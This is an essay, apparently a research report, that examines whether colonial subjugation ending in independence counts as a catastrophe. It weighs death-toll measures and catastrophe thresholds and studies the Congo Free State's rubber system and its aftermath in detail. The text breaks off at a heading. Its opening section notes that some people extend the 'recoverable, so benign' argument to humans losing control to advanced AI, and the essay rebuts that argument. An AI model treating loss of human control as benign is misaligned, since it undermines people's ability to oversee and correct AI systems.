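# Whether generations of subjugation that end in independence count as a catastrophe

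## The question, and what counts as a catastrophe

From the late fifteenth century, European states conquered or annexed most of the Americas, much of Asia and nearly all of Africa. Most of that rule has ended. According to the United Nations, about 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in territories dependent on colonial powers when the UN was founded in 1945. More than 80 former colonies have become independent since then, and fewer than 2 million people live in the 17 territories the UN still lists as not governing themselves.

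Some readers of that record find it reassuring. If so many peoples fell under a stronger power and came out the other side, they reason, then falling under a stronger power is not the worst thing that can happen, and perhaps not a catastrophe at all. People have carried the thought over to the future as well, including a future in which humans lose control to advanced AI. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

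1. Most colonised peoples survived conquest and foreign rule.
2. Most of their territories are sovereign states today.
3. So subjugation by a stronger power is usually recoverable.
4. So it is a benign outcome.

Subjugation here means rule over a people by outsiders whom that people cannot remove or hold to account. A bad state is recoverable if it can end and leave later generations with prospects about as good as the ones their ancestors lost. An outcome is benign if it gives no strong reason to have prevented it. Calling an outcome benign is therefore a stronger claim than calling it recoverable. Step 4 follows from step 3 only with the further premise that if a people can recover from something, nobody had a strong reason to prevent it.

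Stated that plainly, the premise is hard to believe. A man who serves twenty years for a murder he did not commit, and then goes free with compensation and decent prospects, has in some sense recovered, but the court still had strong reason not to convict him. The premise is even weaker for a whole people, because most of those who recover are not those who suffered. Someone who dies in the fifth year of an occupation gains nothing when it ends in the sixtieth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work supplies much of the vocabulary in this area, rejected the premise early on. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) distinguished "endurable" disasters, which the victims can recover from or cope with, from "terminal" ones, which annihilate or irreversibly cripple them. He added that calling a global risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". One of his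 examples was a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade and falls.

A defender of the argument can do better than simply assert the premise. One reply is that "benign" only meant benign compared with extermination. That is true, but it concedes most of step 4, since almost anything is better than extermination. A defender could also argue that later generations gained enough to outweigh what earlier ones suffered, or that the subject people would have fared no better under their own rulers. Evidence bears on both claims, but each needs separate evidence, and neither follows from the fact of independence.

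The earlier steps are also shakier than they look. Our World in Data's *A century ago, around half of today's independent countries were European colonies* reports that 97 of the countries that are independent today were colonies in 1925. Its *Number of European overseas colonies* defines colonies by the borders of present-day independent countries, so the data only count places that are now sovereign. Peoples whom settlers destroyed, or who now live as minorities in states run by others, have no entry of their own. Bostrom himself mentions in passing that genocide annihilated several Native American nations, and these are the exceptions left out by the word "most" in step 1.

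Step 2 also concerns territories, while step 1 concerns peoples. Independence means the legal sovereignty of a territory, which does not by itself mean that every people there governs itself. Some territories that left the UN's list joined another state or entered into free association with one instead of becoming states of their own.

### Three questions that the argument runs together

Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating three different questions as one.

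- Was the period a catastrophe for the people who lived in it?
- Did the people recover?
- Was it the end of humanity's future?

A catastrophe, in the plain sense, is an event or period that does very great harm to many people, whether or not they or their descendants later recover. Whether a period was a catastrophe depends on what happened to the people alive during it, including how many died, how many worked under the whip or lost their land, and what they could decide for themselves. Nothing that happens afterwards can change these facts.

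Judging whether a people has recovered means comparing the prospects of later generations with those the conquest took away. It also means defining "the people", since descendants of survivors, citizens of the successor state and speakers of the old language may be different groups with different fortunes.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that destroys most of the value or potential of humanity's future. No colonial regime came close to causing one, however much of a particular people it destroyed. A global catastrophe, which lies between the ordinary sense of "catastrophe" and the existential one, is a catastrophe that passes some stated worldwide threshold, usually a number or share of deaths. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* criticizes the common use of "existential" and "global catastrophic" as if they were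 interchangeable, and adds that an existential catastrophe need not look like a disaster while it is happening. A period can also be a disaster, and look like one to everyone living through it, without affecting humanity's long-run prospects.

The answers can therefore differ for the same event. The Black Death was a catastrophe for the Europeans who lived through it, but Europe recovered and humanity still had a future. The argument for benign subjugation moves without justification from "they recovered", and sometimes from "humanity survived", to "it was no catastrophe".

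Bostrom's own prose shows how easily this happens. In the same paper he wrote that even the worst wars and plagues of the past, though tragic for those affected, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, sharply attacks that passage. It argues that a scale that ranks genocide below "existential" comes close to rationalising the suffering of oppressed peoples, so long as something called humanity survives. The chapter also draws on the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others now dread from climate change, such as ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration.

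The charge goes too far as a reading of Bostrom's definitions, but it is a fair warning about how people use them. Bostrom says outright that endurable disasters can be extremely horrible, and that the same event can be terminal for a persecuted group. Still, a reader told that colonial conquest was "not existential" has the answer to one question, and may well think it answers the other two.

### Killed, excess deaths, population decline

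People usually measure the size of a catastrophe by a number, and writers on colonial history use at least three kinds, often without saying which. People killed are those who died by direct violence, such as those shot, hanged or burned in their villages. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected under a stated baseline, and they include deaths from hunger, exhaustion or disease that the regime caused. Population decline is the fall in the number of inhabitants, which also reflects births that did not happen and people who fled across a border and lived.

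The figures can differ widely. In an invented example, a region of 10 million people normally has 300,000 deaths and 350,000 births a year. It then spends ten years under a regime of forced labour. Over that decade 5 million people die, 400,000 of them killed by soldiers, and only 2 million are born.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People killed | direct violence only | 0.4 million |
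| Excess deaths | 5 million minus the 3 million expected | 2 million |
| Population decline | 10 million at the start, 7 million at the end | 3 million |
| Shortfall against the expected population | 10.5 million expected, 7 million present | 3.5 million |

The shortfall of 3.5 million consists of 2 million excess deaths and 1.5 million missing births. (This sum is simplified, because in a real population the expected births and deaths would change with its size and age structure.) All four figures describe the same decade, and a careless writer could report any of them as "the death toll". The number of excess deaths also depends on the baseline. If a historian treats 350,000 deaths a year as normal for the region because the years before the regime were already bad, excess deaths fall to 1.5 million, even though the same number of people died. Where nobody took a census at the start, as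 in much of colonial Africa, an opening figure like the 10 million here is a guess, and any error in it carries over into the estimated decline.

### How a threshold decides the verdict

What counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold chosen. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, used two. He took death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, and divided each by the world population when the event began. His looser threshold includes any event that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, however long it took. He found 85 such events, 51 of them after 1500. His stricter threshold includes only events that killed at least 1% and lasted less than a decade. Seventeen events meet it, 11 of them since 1500, which gives a rate of about 2% a year.

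In 1900 about 1.6 billion people were alive, so the strict 1% bar stood at 16 million deaths. Suppose a regime then ruled a region of 20 million people and caused the deaths of half of them in eight years. Those 10 million deaths are about 0.6% of the world's population, so the regime falls short of the strict bar. It would have had to kill four in every five of its subjects to reach it. The 0.1% bar stood at 1.6 million deaths, and the regime's toll is about six times that. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of the book. The regime's toll is at about that threshold.

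Duration matters as much as the death toll. If the regime killed people over twelve years, it would not make the strict list as a single event, however many died. The Congo Free State is excluded on duration alone because it lasted from 1885 to 1908.

The number of deaths needed to count as a catastrophe also rises as the world's population grows. Ten million deaths in Bengal around 1770 were 1.2% of humanity; the same number in 1900 would have been 0.6%. An older table in a draft of the study, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, puts the Great Chinese Famine of 1959–61 at 29 million deaths in a world of 2.97 billion people. This is just under 1%, and the famine is absent from the strict list.

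Steinhardt's events include colonial rule, though under other names. The table shows the clearest cases from his draft, with the 1% threshold calculated from his population figures.

| Event | Deaths | 1% bar at the time | Share of humanity | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox in Mexico, 1519–20 | 6 million | 5.1 million | 1.3% | Epidemic |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico, 1545–48 | 9 million | 5.1 million | 1.7% | Epidemic |
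| Bengal famine, 1769–73 | 10 million | 8.2 million | 1.2% | Famine |
| Famine in India, China, Brazil and northern Africa, 1876–79 | 17 million | 13.8 million | 1.2% | Famine |
| European colonisation of the Americas, 1492–1691 | 26 million | 5.0 million | 5.2% | War (too slow for the strict list) |

Four of the 11 strict catastrophes since 1500 happened, at least in part, during European conquest or under European rule. Smallpox reached Mexico with the Spanish invasion. Cocoliztli, a disease whose cause is still disputed, struck a population that Spain had ruled for a generation. The East India Company was collecting Bengal's taxes when the famine began there. Two others were Indian famines in the 1780s and 1790s, but they mainly struck regions that Indian rulers still governed.

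No colonial conquest is on the strict list under its own name. On these figures, the colonisation of the Americas killed a larger share of humanity than either world war, but it is excluded because it took two centuries. Spread evenly, the deaths come to little more than 0.1% of the world's population in any five years. Yet two episodes within it, the Mexican epidemics, qualify easily, so whether a conquest counts depends on how it is divided into events.

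Pooling has the opposite effect. The entry for 1876–79 exceeds its threshold by about 3 million deaths. Far more than 3 million people died in northern China, so British India's share would not have made the list by itself.

These choices are reasonable for Steinhardt's purpose, which was to estimate how often global disasters occur. The speed rule is even-handed, since the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed 28 million people, or 2.2% of humanity, also fails it. He warns that many historical death tolls rest on guesswork, and he stresses that most of the events had several causes, including bad government, though each gets only one label. He did not give genocides a separate category because they often coincided with wars whose death tolls already included them.

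His data may also be least complete in the size range where colonial cases would fall. Among fast events of 1% or more, frequency falls roughly in proportion to size, so events of 10% occur about a tenth as often as events of 1%. If that pattern held for smaller events, those of 0.1% would occur about 0.2 times a year. He finds a rate of 0.08 and suggests that smaller disasters may have gone unrecorded.

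A people's absence from such a list doesn't show that they escaped catastrophe. If every member of a nation of 100,000 had died in 1900, the toll would still have been less than a tenth of even the looser threshold. To judge whether a period was a catastrophe for those who lived in it, it makes sense to measure the harm against their own population rather than the world's.

### The five cases

Independence came to the five territories over almost seventy years.

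| Territory | Foreign rule | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | English conquest complete by 1603; part of the United Kingdom from 1801 | 1922, for 26 of the 32 counties |
| British India | East India Company from the mid-eighteenth century; British Crown from 1858 | 1947, as India and Pakistan |
| Gold Coast | British colony from 1874 | 1957, as Ghana |
| Congo | King Leopold II's Congo Free State from 1885; Belgian colony from 1908 | 1960 |
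| Namibia | Germany from 1884; South Africa from 1915 | 1990 |

Ireland became independent well before the main wave of decolonization. New states appeared fastest in the early 1960s, largely in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Did Decolonization Reshape the World*. Alloprof's *Decolonization*, a Quebec teaching resource, identifies Namibia as the last African colony to gain sovereignty.

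All five territories produced sovereign states, so using them as cases means accepting the argument's second step and looking for problems in the rest of the argument. The cases cannot show how often conquered peoples disappeared, because they include none that did.

This report includes the Congo because of the scale of death under a regime that ended, and to ask what formal independence repaired afterwards. In British India, cause is harder to establish because famines had struck the subcontinent before the British came. That case depends on how many deaths foreign rule caused and on what changed once Indians governed themselves.

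The fate of a people can differ from that of the territory they live in, as it did for the Herero and Nama. Germany waged a war of extermination against both between 1904 and 1908. Namibia, where this happened, is now independent, but both peoples are minorities there.

Ireland is a useful example for the defender who appeals to later gains. It lost a great part of its people to famine and emigration in the 1840s and is now among the richest countries in Europe. It is also the least typical colony of the five. *Years a country was a European overseas colony* (Herre and Arriagada, 2023) relies on data that cover only overseas possessions, a category that fits Ireland badly because Ireland sent members to the parliament in London for more than a century. Ireland still counts under the definition of subjugation above, because Irish voters could not remove a British government that the rest of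 the kingdom supported.

Of the five cases, the Gold Coast is the most favourable for step 4 because it is the strongest candidate for benign subjugation. Living standards rose there under British rule, and the colony became self-governing without a war of independence.

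## The Congo Free State: forced labour and the number of dead

In 1885 the European powers recognised King Leopold II of Belgium as the personal sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory more than 75 times the size of Belgium. Neither the Belgian parliament nor the people who lived there had any control over how he governed it. Leopold ruled it until 1908, when Belgium annexed it under pressure from an international campaign against his regime.

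Historians generally agree that the population fell steeply between 1885 and the early 1920s. But their estimates of the fall range from about 1 million people to 10 million, and they disagree about how much of it Leopold's regime caused. Without an agreed death toll, the judgement that this was a catastrophe has to rest on either the lowest credible figure or something other than the number of dead.

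### How the rubber system worked

At first the Free State was little more than a loose network of armed trading posts along the Congo River and its tributaries, and it was always close to bankruptcy. Officials seized ivory and made nearby villagers supply food and carry loads. Around 1890, the inflatable tyre set off a boom in demand for rubber, which gatherers could tap from wild vines in the Congo's forests.

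In 1891 Leopold's government claimed all "vacant" land for the state, a category in which it included forest and uncultivated ground. The claim covered the vast majority of the rubber forests, so the rubber that villagers tapped from the vines now belonged to the state. European traders also lost the rubber business. Their protests formed the core of the later humanitarian campaign, as the historian Roes (2010) explains in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*.

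The state then leased large tracts to private companies in which it kept a big financial stake. The Anversoise company got 160,000 square kilometres in the north, and the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company, or ABIR, got a similar area further south. Leopold held another 250,000 square kilometres himself as a Crown Domain.

He also needed people to do the gathering. The state took its taxes in labour because most of the country had no money economy, and it did so on the principle that colonised peoples should pay for their own administration and "civilization". Together, the land claim and the labour tax turned much of the Congo into what Roes calls "an enormous plantation".

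In ABIR's territory the tax was 3 or 4 kilograms of dried rubber per man per fortnight. The company's agent listed all the men in the villages under him and gave each one a quota, according to Robert Harms, a historian of the region whom Roes quotes. Four kilos of dry rubber took eight kilos of liquid. The vines near most villages soon gave out, and men had to go further and further into the forest. An official in the Mongala basin estimated that gatherers there needed about 24 full days a month to meet their quotas. In return they usually got some cloth or beads, a portion of salt, or a knife.

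Only about 3,000 Europeans lived in the country in 1900, far too few to supervise this work. ABIR's agents therefore stationed armed sentries, often former slaves, in the villages. The sentries lived at the villagers' expense, and flogged, imprisoned or shot those who fell behind. Each ABIR post also had about eighty men with modern rifles, and the state kept a larger force at Basankusu that could reach any part of the territory by steamer within a few days. The companies also drew local chiefs into the system, as the economists Lowes and Montero (2016) describe in *Blood Rubber*.

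When a village fell short, agents took hostages, often the wives of the men in the forest and sometimes the chiefs. The authorities in Brussels denied the practice but supplied each station with a manual that explained how to do it. In July 1902 one ABIR post recorded 44 chiefs in its prison. Two other posts, at Bongandanga and Mompono, each recorded three to ten prisoner deaths a day in 1899. If even the lower rate had lasted a year, more than 1,000 people would have died in each prison. When villages repeatedly fell short, the state and the companies sent expeditions that massacred people and burned houses and crops.

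Most people now know the Free State from photographs of Congolese with severed hands. Officers worried that soldiers would waste cartridges on hunting or hoard them for a mutiny, so they demanded a hand for each bullet as proof that it had killed someone. In 1899 an American missionary, William Sheppard, saw 81 right hands drying over a fire. The chief who showed him the hands, an ally of the state, said he had to cut off the hands of the dead to show officials how many people he had killed. Soldiers who had shot an animal sometimes cut off a living person's hand to account for the bullet.

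Several historians, among them Jean Stengers and David Van Reybrouck, reject the common belief that officials routinely had hands cut off as a punishment for missing a quota. In their view, most people who survived losing a hand had been shot by soldiers and left for dead. That would make the photographs weaker evidence of punishment for missed quotas, but a basket of hands taken from corpses is still evidence of killing on a large scale.

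Leopold's administrators pressed their agents for more rubber, paid them for producing it and left most of the methods to them, so they did not need to order each cruelty. The state's revenue from its lands rose from about 150,000 francs in 1890 to more than 18 million in 1901. In November 1903 the government limited forced labour to 40 hours a month per adult, far less than the 24 days reported from the Mongala basin. But it also drew up a table for converting produce into hours worked, which gave officials ample scope to exceed the limit. At the same time, the administration in Brussels made clear that revenue should keep rising.

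According to Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, all the colonial powers granted concessions to private companies, which in Africa typically involved violence. The French soon copied Leopold's system in their own part of the Congo basin. The Free State's government curbed its concession system in 1906, but by then some districts had run out of rubber or of people to collect it. In others, such as Kasai, forced collection continued past 1908.

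### Casement and the Commission of Enquiry

Missionaries and former officials had been reporting atrocities for years when the British House of Commons passed a resolution against the Free State in May 1903. Roger Casement, the British consul at Boma, then toured the country to investigate. He delivered his report in December, and the Free State authorities received a revised version two months later. Casement estimated that the population had fallen by 3 million.

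Leopold's supporters disputed the stories, and in 1904 the king appointed a Commission of Enquiry. Its members confirmed the atrocities, and their report, published in October 1905, included a chapter on depopulation and its causes. Their findings carry more weight than a campaigner's pamphlet because Leopold had strong reason to want a different answer. The report is much better evidence of what the regime did than of how many people died, since nobody had yet counted the population.

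### How forced labour became famine and epidemic

The system killed people through famine as well as violence. Farmers in ABIR's territory had to clear new fields regularly because the old ones wore out, but the men were away collecting rubber and nobody cleared them. The women replanted exhausted soil and got smaller harvests, some of which the sentries took. Famine struck the district around the post at Bonginda in 1899, and in 1900 missionaries wrote of a "terrible famine" across the whole concession.

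Hunger lowered people's resistance to infection while the state was moving soldiers, porters and labourers over much longer distances than before. Smallpox and sleeping sickness spread along the routes they travelled. One estimate puts deaths from sleeping sickness at 500,000 in 1901 alone. Soldiers took women wherever they were posted, spreading venereal diseases that can cause infertility.

The damage went well beyond the rubber districts. Demands for food and porters fell most heavily on the Lower Congo, near the coast. Military columns of soldiers, slaves, porters and families raided villages for food and captives as they marched. Slave and ivory traders linked to Zanzibar, Angola and the Nile had already brought war to many parts of the basin before Leopold's officers arrived. Some of the disruption would therefore have happened without him, but his armies added greatly to it.

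### Where the figure of 10 million comes from

The best-known estimate, from Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), is a loss of roughly 10 million people. A Belgian government commission had written in 1919 that the population had fallen by half, and Hochschild found support for this in local research by the historian Jan Vansina and others, who used sources such as oral traditions, genealogies and church records. The first official census, in 1924, found about 10 million people. Hochschild reasoned that if this was half of the earlier population, the population had fallen from about 20 million, a loss of 10 million.

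Nobody measured the initial population of 20 million. That figure and the loss are both calculated from the final count and an estimate of the share of the population lost. If the final count is N and the share lost is s, the loss is N × s / (1 − s). With N at 10 million, the loss is 2.5 million if the share is one fifth, 5 million if it is one third, 10 million if it is one half and 15 million if it is 60%.

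The evidence for the fraction is therefore crucial, and much of it is poor. The demographer Sanderson (2000), in *Le Congo belge entre mythe et réalité*, examined 154 Belgian texts about the Congo's population, published between 1885 and 1955. Fear of depopulation was common throughout the literature, but 79 texts gave no source for their claims, and only 12 dated from before 1908. Of the 83 texts about a single province, about half dealt with Équateur, where ABIR had operated, or Léopoldville. A writer who generalised from Équateur to the whole country would have overstated the loss.

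Officials also had reasons to shape the story. The Belgian administrators who took over in 1908 wanted to show that they were different from Leopold, and the 1919 report appeared as they were adopting policies to raise the birth rate. By the early 1950s their successors were announcing that the population had grown ever since 1925, without mentioning what had happened earlier.

None of this rules out that the population halved. When Sanderson wrote his article, specialists generally accepted that it had. He cites Léon de Saint Moulin, who estimated a fall from between 15 and 20 million in about 1885 to 10 million in about 1925. But that is a halving only if the population started at 20 million. If it started at 15 million, the loss was one third.

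Other historians think that any total is guesswork. William Roger Louis and Jean Stengers edited E. D. Morel's history of the Congo reform movement, which he had led. They called the population figures for the start of Leopold's rule "wild guesses" and dismissed Morel's attempt to calculate the losses, and others like it, as "but figments of the imagination". Critics trace some of the early totals to fanciful calculations by the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, who had set up Leopold's first posts on the river and based his figures on what he saw.

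### Working backwards from later censuses

In his doctoral thesis, Sanderson instead reconstructed death rates between 1937 and 1956 from the age and sex structure of the population in colonial statistics. He used model life tables, which are standard schedules of how many people survive from one age to the next, based on populations with good records. He then projected the population backwards from 1955 to 1885.

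Backward projection estimates a country's earlier population from a later census. Leaving migration aside, the earlier population equals the later one, plus the deaths in between, minus the births. To go back five years, a demographer makes everyone five years younger, removes the children not yet born and adds back the deaths implied by a life table. The method works best for years close to the census. Someone aged 30 in 1900 would have been 85 in 1955, so almost none of the adults of the rubber years appear in the later figures. The modeller therefore has to assume birth and death rates for the decades that matter most here.

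In 2020 Sanderson published three such scenarios. He estimated the 1885 population at 10 to 15 million and concluded that the demographically possible decline ranged from 1 to 5 million. He considered the scenario with the smallest decline the most reasonable, and the one with the largest very extreme but still possible.

The table shows how much these results depend on the starting population estimate. The 1924 population is fixed at 10 million, and the fall is spread evenly over 39 years.

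| Population assumed for 1885 | Loss by 1924 | Share lost | Average fall per year | Comparable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 10 million | 50% | 1.8% | Hochschild |
| 15 million | 5 million | 33% | 1.0% | Sanderson's upper limit |
| 12.5 million | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.6% | A 20% fall, which some scholars propose |
| 11 million | 1 million | 9% | 0.2% | Sanderson's lower limit |

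Every extra million people that a historian assumes for 1885 adds a million to the estimated loss. If the later population was 10 million, raising the 1885 figure by just over a third, from 11 million to 15 million, makes the estimated loss five times as large.

The fourth column helps to explain why a demographer might doubt the highest figure. For the population to halve, deaths would have had to exceed births by about 18 per 1,000 people every year, across the whole country, for almost four decades. Some districts clearly suffered at least that badly for a time, but it is hard to believe that they all did for so long.

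The census could also be wrong, and an error would shift the estimates in opposite directions. If officials missed 2 million people in 1924, a historian who starts from 15 million in 1885 would find a loss of 3 million instead of 5 million, while one who assumes the population fell by half would find a loss of 12 million instead of 10 million.

### Why Vansina withdrew his figure

Hochschild had cited Jan Vansina's early work to support the claim that the population had halved, but Vansina later gave up his figure of 50%. He had studied the Kuba, a kingdom in the Kasai region, since the 1950s. In *Being Colonized* (2010), he concluded that the Kuba population had risen between 1880 and 1900 and then fallen by about 25% between 1900 and 1919, mainly through disease. He also warned against simply extending numbers from the rubber provinces to the whole country.

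The growth before 1900 came while the Kuba were still largely outside Leopold's control, so it does not show that his rule did little harm for half of its existence. In his last interview, which Vanhee (2019) published as *This Guy has become a Complete Savage*, Vansina explained that Kuba kings had kept Europeans at a distance because visitors believed that the kingdom had a powerful army. Only in 1899 did an officer realise that the Kuba had no guns. That year a young Belgian official in search of ivory attacked and looted the capital, and a second attack followed in 1900. The decline that Vansina found began at about the time the Kuba fell under Leopold's control.

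Conquest also left the Kuba vulnerable to harms not included in a count of battle deaths. Several new kings died in quick succession, probably in a mumps epidemic. After a rebellion in 1904, a concession company moved in for the region's high-quality rubber and, in Vansina's words, "ruined the country pretty quickly". By 1908–09 the abuses had led to a famous court case.

Yet the Kuba were luckier than many others. Their art had made them famous abroad, and British consuls visited their capital between 1910 and 1913, when Britain was still deciding whether to accept Belgium's title to the Congo. Vansina thought this attention gave them some protection. Their intense rubber period lasted about four years, while ABIR's began in the early 1890s. The Kuba's estimated loss of 25% is therefore no better as a national average than the 50% estimate it replaced, but it does show that rapid decline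 was possible. A fall of a quarter in 19 years is about 1.5% a year, close to the rate required to reach Hochschild's total, though it occurred in only one kingdom and lasted half as long.

### Violence, disease and missing births

Vansina estimated that violence killed fewer than 5% of the Kuba and their neighbours, the Kete. If the Kuba population fell by 25%, violence accounts for at most about a fifth of their decline. Most historians now consider disease the main direct cause of death in the country as a whole. Nobody can give national percentages, partly because officials, who called punitive expeditions *promenades* (walks), seldom recorded the people they killed.

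A third explanation is that too few children were born. The demographer Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, argues that the country lost population between 1885 and 1940 because disease had made many people infertile. If so, earlier writers were wrong to attribute the decline mainly to extra deaths. The question is hard to settle from later censuses, because a shortage of people born around 1905 could mean either that few babies were born then or that many of them died.

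The split has also had political consequences from the start. Free State officials blamed smallpox and sleeping sickness when critics accused them of emptying the country, but in many places people passed down the account that rubber had killed more people than either disease. Roes, writing in 2010, described a similar division among scholars. The "maximalists", then dominant, held that about half the population had died. The "agnostics" stressed the poor data and the epidemics, for which they thought Europeans bore little responsibility.

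Roes accepts that violence alone did not cause the decline, but he denies that anyone can neatly separate famine, disease, war and forced labour. This seems right. A man might go hungry for months because he had to collect rubber when he should have been clearing a field, then catch smallpox from a passing column of porters and die. A doctor would correctly record smallpox, but a historian asking what difference the regime made would also be right to count the hunger and the porters. The share of deaths "due to disease" is therefore a poor guide to the share that the regime caused.

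Still, it is wrong on every one of these estimates, including Hochschild's, to describe the whole decline as the number of people Leopold killed. Sleeping sickness might have spread under any government that opened the river to trade, so not every death from it can be attributed to him. The usual estimates also run to the early 1920s, and Belgium had governed the Congo since 1908. Vansina thought that influenza killed about 5% of the Congolese, and the great influenza pandemic came in 1918–19, after Leopold's rule had ended.

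### The dispute over the word genocide

The 1948 UN convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Hochschild and the Congolese political scientist Georges Nzongola-Ntalaja both reject the label for the Free State because they find no policy of exterminating any people. The regime wanted rubber and needed workers to gather it. Van Reybrouck agrees and calls the deaths the "collateral damage" of a rapacious policy of exploitation.

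On the other side, the historian Robert Weisbord argues that an attempt to eliminate part of a people is enough to count as genocide under the convention, and that the Free State made such an attempt. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide", wrote of "an unambiguous genocide" there in a 1950s manuscript. The genocide scholar Adam Jones points to the shortage of men in later population figures. The dispute is mostly about intent. Hochschild rejects the word but still ranks the Congo among the most appalling slaughters people have ever caused.

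### The verdict at the lowest estimate

The lowest credible estimate is Sanderson's preferred scenario, in which the population fell by about 1 million. This is modest by global standards. Even if deaths accounted for the whole fall, the total would be below the looser of Steinhardt's two thresholds, which was about 1.6 million deaths at the time. But in this scenario the Congo's population still shrank by about one-eleventh over the period. That figure is an average over the whole territory, including districts that the rubber companies never reached.

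The shortfall in population may also be larger than the net fall of 1 million. Suppose births would normally have exceeded deaths by 50,000 a year. A population of 11 million would then have grown to about 13 million by 1924, and the shortfall would be 3 million, including both excess deaths and children never born. Vansina cautions that populations in the region fluctuated considerably before colonial rule, so nobody knows whether this one would have grown. If it would have shrunk anyway, the regime's share of the loss would be smaller.

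A sceptic could attribute all of Sanderson's 1 million to epidemics that would have come anyway. Even then, the period could be called a catastrophe without relying on population figures. Leopold's own commissioners confirmed the atrocities. Company posts recorded their dead hostages, and missionaries reported famine across a concession of well over 100,000 square kilometres. For more than a decade, men in the rubber districts worked under threat of flogging, the capture of their wives or death, for a government they could not remove. This was very great harm to many people, whatever the 1924 census ought to be compared with. Accepting the lowest estimate is a reason to drop the claim that Leopold killed 10 million people, but his rule would still be a catastrophe.

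## The Congo after 1908: what independence did and did not repair

Belgium annexed the Congo on 15 November 1908 and governed it for almost 52 years, more than twice as long as Leopold had. Leopold's last governor-general, Théophile Wahis, and most of his officials kept their posts. They ended the worst violence of the rubber system. The new Colonial Charter also banned forced labour for the profit of companies, but the government did not enforce the ban.

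### Belgian rule, 1908–1960

The colonial administration continued to force people to work, but by less violent means. From about 1910 officials collected a head tax in money. Few villagers had any, so men left for the mines and plantations to earn it. The army took some 260,000 porters for its First World War campaign in German East Africa. From 1917 the administration made farmers grow set crops, above all cotton, for up to 60 days a year. During the Second World War it doubled that limit and sent men back into the forest to gather wild rubber.

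Health did improve, and Belgian doctors ran large campaigns against sleeping sickness. Missionaries opened primary schools across the country. The population was growing again by about 1940 at the latest, and reached roughly 15 million by independence, up from 10 million in the 1924 census. The Congo also had twice as many wage earners as any other African colony.

Belgium allowed no political activity until the late 1950s, and it trained almost no Congolese to take over. In 1960 the country had fewer than 30 Congolese university graduates and no Congolese army officers. Congolese held three of about 5,000 senior posts in the civil service.

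### Why Belgium left so quickly

In 1955 the Belgian academic Jef Van Bilsen caused an outcry by proposing independence in thirty years, but Belgium left in under five. In January 1959 the authorities in Léopoldville, the capital, blocked a political meeting, and soldiers killed dozens of people in the riots that followed. In the months afterward, people in the Lower Congo stopped paying taxes and obeying officials. Belgium could have held on only by force, and its voters did not want to send conscripts to a war like the one France was fighting in Algeria.

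When the government invited Congolese politicians to Brussels in January 1960, they formed a common front and demanded immediate independence. Belgium agreed to 30 June. Many officials thought little would change, since Belgians would still command the army, staff the ministries and own the mines.

### Lumumba, Mobutu and the wars after 1996

That arrangement lasted five days. On 5 July the soldiers mutinied against their Belgian officers. Belgium sent in troops without the new government's consent, and the copper province of Katanga seceded with Belgian help. Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister, asked first the United Nations and then the Soviet Union for help. Escarria Parra (2026) recounts in *Lumumba killing case back in Belgian courts, 65 years later* that Lumumba lost office in September 1960 and that soldiers arrested him about two months later. A firing squad shot him in Katanga in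 January 1961, with Belgian mercenaries assisting, and his killers dissolved the body in acid.

After more secessions and rebellions, the army chief, Joseph-Désiré Mobutu, seized power in November 1965. He ruled for almost 32 years with a single legal party and, for most of that time, Western support. In the 1970s he expropriated foreign businesses, many of which ended up under state ownership. Corruption was rampant. Mobutu's government spent only 1.5% of its budget in Équateur, according to Lowes and Montero, although he came from that region.

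In 1996, two years after the genocide in Rwanda, Rwanda and Uganda backed a rebellion that overthrew President Mobutu Sese Seko. A second war, from 1998 to 2003, drew in several more African armies. Fighting has recurred in the east since then, and in January 2025 the Rwandan-backed M23 rebels captured the city of Goma.

The best-known estimate of the Congo's death toll, from the aid organisation the International Rescue Committee, is 5.4 million excess deaths between August 1998 and April 2007, mostly from disease and hunger. The Human Security Report Project, a Canadian research group, objected mainly to the baseline. The Committee had used the average death rate for sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 per 1,000 people a month, but the Project thought 2.0 was more realistic for a country that was already very poor. In a population of about 55 million, that difference removes 27,500 excess deaths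 a month, and it cut the estimate for the six years from 2001 from about 2.8 million to about 0.9 million. Even 0.9 million excess deaths are a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, and they occurred in an independent Congo.

### Income per head since 1960

Income per head was a little over $1,000 in 1960, according to the World Bank's series in constant 2015 dollars. It peaked in the mid-1970s and fell to roughly a third of the 1960 level by the early 2000s. By 2024 it had recovered to between $500 and $600, about half its level at independence.

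The comparison somewhat overstates living standards under colonial rule. The 1960 average includes the profits of Belgian mining companies and the salaries of almost 90,000 Europeans, so most Congolese lived on much less. Life expectancy has also risen, from about 41 years at independence to about 60 now. Still, a fall by half in average income over more than six decades is hard to reconcile with the idea that sovereignty brought recovery.

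Researchers cannot use national averages to separate the effects of Leopold's rule from the effects of what came later. They need to compare places that had the same rulers after 1908 but different experiences before then.

### Two sides of a concession border

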